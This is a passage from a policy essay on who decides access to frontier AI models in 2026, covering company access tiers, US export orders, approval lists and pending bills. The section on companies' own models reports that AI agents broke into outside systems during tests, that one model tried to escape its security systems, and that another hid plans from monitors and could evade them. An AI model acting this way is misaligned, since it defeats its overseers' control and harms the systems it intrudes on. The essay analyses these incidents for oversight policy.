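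These programmes let a few AI companies decide who may use the best tools to defend computer networks. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The companies OpenAI named as early supporters of its scheme in April were mostly large banks and technology firms, including Goldman Sachs, Citi, Cisco and Nvidia, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

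Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to release fully. Some approved security vendors can build OpenAI's restricted models into their products, which may give them an advantage over rivals that OpenAI has not approved. Unlike a judge ruling on a warrant, an AI company can have a financial interest in its decision, because it may gain a customer by approving an applicant or hold back a competitor by refusing one. There is no public evidence that either company has refused anyone for commercial reasons, but such a refusal would be very hard for an outsider to detect.

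Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it refuses can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but its guidance mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. This is weak protection by Mechanick's test of whether a procedure lets the people affected contest a decision.

However, someone has to decide who gets access, and a company can review applications faster than most agencies and knows what its model can do. A defender refused by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI. That option helps less when both companies distrust the same applicants, such as new firms or researchers in certain countries. An independent panel that heard appeals and saw the confidential reasons for refusals would answer much of the objection. It could start with appeals from the few organisations whose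 work depends on the higher tiers.

### What the companies do with their own models

Controls on customer access do not restrict a company's own use of its models. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company was therefore running these agents with weaker safeguards than it applied to its public products.

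On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Even perfect identity checks on customers would not have prevented these intrusions, because they began inside the company.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes further controls for Astra, including monitoring everything the model does internally and an evaluation it had to pass before staff could use it. These controls amount to sign-off and logging inside the company, and they have the usual weakness that the people who approve requests are colleagues of the people who make them.

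The model itself shows signs of improvement. In a simulation without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But logs may be less useful for controlling Astra, because OpenAI also found that it is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try.

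### Data that could settle the question

Nobody can yet say whether these gates reduce attacks, because the figures that companies publish mostly count flaws and partners. Companies could start by reporting how many people apply to each tier, how many are refused and why, and how many approved users are later expelled for misuse. On their own, though, these numbers would be as hard to interpret as warrant approval rates.

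Planted applications would be more informative. With the company's agreement, outside testers could submit fake applications of varying quality and record how many the company approved. They could also recruit real defenders with unusual backgrounds to apply and record how many it refused. The two rates would show how well the gate separates the groups, which is what matters most in the model of friction and bans described earlier.

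Investigators of real attacks could record whether the attacker used a gated model, a public one or an open-weight one, and how they got access. If a stricter gate worked, the number of attacks using gated models should fall. Investigators would also need to count all attacks, because some attackers may switch to another model. Companies would have to share records with investigators, since victims often cannot tell which model the attacker used.

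The value of the head start is easier to measure. Whenever a new open-weight model appears, researchers could run it on the April 2026 versions of important programs and list the serious flaws it finds. They could check how many of those flaws defenders had already fixed and how many users had installed the fixes. If most flaws were fixed and most users had the fixes, the months of restricted access had protected them from flaws that anyone could now find, but if few were, the delay had mostly postponed the danger.

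A company with more qualified applicants than it can admit at once could also test whether access protects defenders. It could admit them in random order and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. Breaches are probably too rare to use as the measure. If 5 percent of organisations without access suffered a serious breach each year and access cut this to 4 percent, a trial would need about 6,700 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could instead count the serious flaws that remain in each organisation's systems after three months. This would require far fewer organisations because most have some flaws to count.

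## Government gates on AI models in 2026

Until June 2026, AI companies largely decided who could use their most dangerous models. The US government then began to take part in those decisions, and within a month it moved from voluntary reviews to a compulsory licence and back to informal approvals.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks had made sure the order avoided a licensing system, which he thought would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. Heath objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

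### A licence that worked as a ban

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. That Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before letting anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

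The order was formally a gate, because Americans could keep using both models and Anthropic could apply for licences for everyone else. But the company shut out all its customers that night because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from her American colleague. An American driver's licence does not normally show citizenship either. Many people also use Claude through an employer's account or another company's cloud service, where Anthropic presumably knows even less about them. Even a low error rate would have mattered, because Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a check wrongly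 passed 1 percent of those, a million people would have had access that the order forbade.

Anthropic might have kept some Americans connected if it had had a few weeks to check passports. The November rule on chips in foreign data centres, by contrast, gave existing operators 90 days to get a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A company that already had such controls could treat a similar order as a licence requirement, but it would have to check every user's documents.

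### The evidence behind the order

An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning that it had bypassed the model's safeguards. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. The official said the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The restriction was therefore meant partly as a delay to give defenders time.

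The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

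Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

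Shutting everyone out was hard to justify under the five premises of the argument for friction. Legitimate use was valuable, and nationality was a poor screen because it would have let in an American extortionist while excluding a French hospital's security team. Anyone could also get the reported capability from another AI model. In the earlier model of the choice, r was 1 for this technique, so a ban could not have done better than a gate. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so it had little time to erode.

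The government's best argument concerns the fifth premise, that the remaining harm is bearable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a deeper bypass might have released hacking skills that no public model had. Testers had not found one, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Officials had only days to judge the danger and may have had intelligence they couldn't share. Even so, they could have asked Anthropic to block more hacking requests for a few weeks while other users went on writing code and essays.

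### Approved customers

On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. A gate is much easier to run for a few known organisations than for the public, which may explain why the more dangerous model was the one restored.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered the model only to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI didn't name them. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it expected to offer Sol more widely within weeks. But it also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what the model could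 do when combined with other tools.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had reason to expect consequences if it did. Two weeks earlier, the administration had asked Anthropic to delay a release, and an export order followed when Anthropic did not. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight."

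On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help draw up standards for later models. It also promised officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

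It came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic concedes that the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The filter therefore adds some friction for honest programmers in order to block a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

A more useful result may be the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack then needs, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion in effect tests for displacement, and Amazon's finding would score low on it. Officials could use the scale to explain why they had acted, but they should probably not leave the scoring to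 the companies, since a low score lets a company keep selling.

The approvals applied only to customers, so they could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A list with unknown criteria

The approvals grew into a "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies access to the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The administration had not published the framework it used to review models. At the start of September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask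 Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the group accused the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

Six weeks later the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

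Officials may have good reason to hide how they spot a front company, but honest applicants need to know what evidence to bring, as applicants to Anthropic's verification tiers do. Without that information, a bank with lobbyists in Washington has a large advantage over a small firm that maintains hospital software, even though the bank doesn't necessarily deserve more trust or need the model more. Under the second premise, a procedure must hold back harmful users more than legitimate ones, and nobody outside the administration can check whether this one does. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because officials can loosen unpublished criteria without anyone noticing.

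A short delay while a small group tests the model is easier to defend. If the public gets the model after a few weeks, most legitimate users lose little and defenders gain some time. Requiring approval for every release is harder to defend. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill to license advanced models as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already did.

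### What the law demands of an approval system

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model could survive in American courts if Congress passed a law for the purpose. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The June order avoided this requirement by making reviews voluntary, while the Commerce Department relied on existing export law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the authority for the export restriction may be questionable. Rep. Ted Lieu, who wants developers to be able to shut down dangerous models, says the department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

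Approval rules can also limit free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an arms-export licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that the program was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They expect courts to allow an approval system either way. When officials must approve speech, judges look for the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship: a quick decision, a censor who has to justify any refusal, and prompt review by a court.

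The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires notice, reasons and a chance to respond at a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. In 1908, for instance, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food the city considered rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue later. By that standard, officials may sometimes pull a dangerous model before holding a hearing, but the company needs to know what concern it has to answer. The June order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says the government had offered only verbal evidence.

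Export law made the restriction harder to challenge in court. The main export statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law the wind farm's developer used to get a judge to block an arbitrary order. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but it negotiated instead, and the department lifted the restriction in 18 days, faster than most lawsuits. A small developer without access to a cabinet secretary might have waited much longer.

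Mark and Scher think approval rules face little risk from due process challenges, but they advise Congress to specify what right a developer has to its model and when that right begins. The timing matters because courts usually protect a permission someone already has more strongly than the hope of getting one, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model from millions of paying customers has a better claim to a hearing than one still waiting for its first approval.

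In their view, the greatest obstacle to approval rules is slow agency rulemaking. Major federal rules typically take four years, so an approval rule would arrive many generations of models late. Congress could write the main requirements into the statute and let the agency update technical thresholds quickly. For open-weight models, Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulation.

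### Three bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main backers | Reps. Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
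| Approval needed for each release | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes | No |
| Who inspects the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would let the government block a model, so the main difference is what happens when the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep the model from being released, while the FRONTIER Act would let it go on sale. An understaffed regulator would therefore cause delays under the MONITOR Act and let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act. It might also start approving everything to clear its backlog, as Utah's judges may have done with warrants.

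A regulator could manage the number of reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, two or three models would be under review at a time. Finding people who can test them properly would be harder. The institute argues that a release gate is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. It thinks that, with so few companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

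This favours the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so the Act would cover the kind of internal activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Because that break-in happened during a hacking test, the evaluators would also have to check that the tests were secure. Evaluators who work inside a company every day can also grow too comfortable with its staff, as FBI agents did with the phone company employees who worked in their office. Rotating the evaluators between companies would help.

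The act would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The act would combine inspection with the option to prohibit a use that officials considered too dangerous to allow under any procedure.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, capabilities that only closed models have today could be freely available well before the first routine inspection. Until then, the emergency power would be the main federal control, and officials would have to use it without an established testing system to inform their decisions.

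Such a power could avoid the problems of June. In July, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) described an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that would let a developer challenge an emergency order at a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it, and then in a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. The bill also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so they could not have used export law for that purpose. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act will include due process and limit emergency powers to "a serious and immediate danger".

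Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

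### The bills and the five premises

All three bills do much better on the first premise than the June restriction, because the public could still use any model that passed. A slow or overcautious regulator could reduce that advantage. The second premise applies only indirectly, since the bills mostly judge models, not users. They would work well if inspectors could tell strong safeguards from weak ones, but companies would still have to separate defenders from attackers. A burdensome review could also discourage small developers more than large ones, as Frazier warns about state AI laws.

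All three are weakest against displacement. An American regulator cannot easily stop someone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, and the Amazon episode showed that one Chinese company's model could match the disputed results. A regulator should therefore have to compare a model with those already available before blocking it, and lift the block once close substitutes have spread.

A statute would probably last better than unpublished criteria, because courts and legislators could see when officials departed from it. The SAFE AI Act, which sets binding standards, would leave less room for erosion than the FRONTIER Act, which sets none, provided that CAISI kept enough skilled staff. On the fifth premise, a power to block is essential if one release could lead to mass deaths, since penalties afterwards would come too late. The MONITOR Act would be the safest if the regulator were inattentive,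 but it would impose the same wait on many models that turned out to be harmless. Requiring approval only above a threshold of dangerous capability would reduce the number of harmless models delayed.

### When the government is the user

These bills mainly restrain companies, but government agencies can also misuse AI. In June Senator Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. It would set guardrails for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. A stricter proposal would ban certain government uses of AI unless Congress approved each one.

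A rule requiring approval by Congress would formally be a gate, but a very narrow one. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has generally been able to give binding approval only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Many sensible requests would fail for lack of time or votes, but inaction would at least favour restraint. When the House voted to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand, the Senate did nothing and the purchases continued. If the purchases had required approval by Congress, the agencies would have had to stop until they won a vote.

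The first premise supports such a rule only for uses that have little legitimate value or an adequate substitute. The rule would suit a decision on whether the military may let AI choose human targets without a person's approval, but not decisions on individual strikes. The public vote would deter officials from requesting uses they could not defend openly, though it would also block some worthwhile uses that depend on secrecy. Agencies might evade the ban by asking a contractor or an ally to run the system, as police did with face recognition, so the ban would have to cover results they receive from others. The ban would probably weaken slowly, because each new exception would need a vote, unless Congress worded one approval so broadly that no further votes were needed. The rule is easiest to justify where a single abuse could do lasting harm, such as secret surveillance of political opponents,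 and hardest where an agency may need to act within hours.
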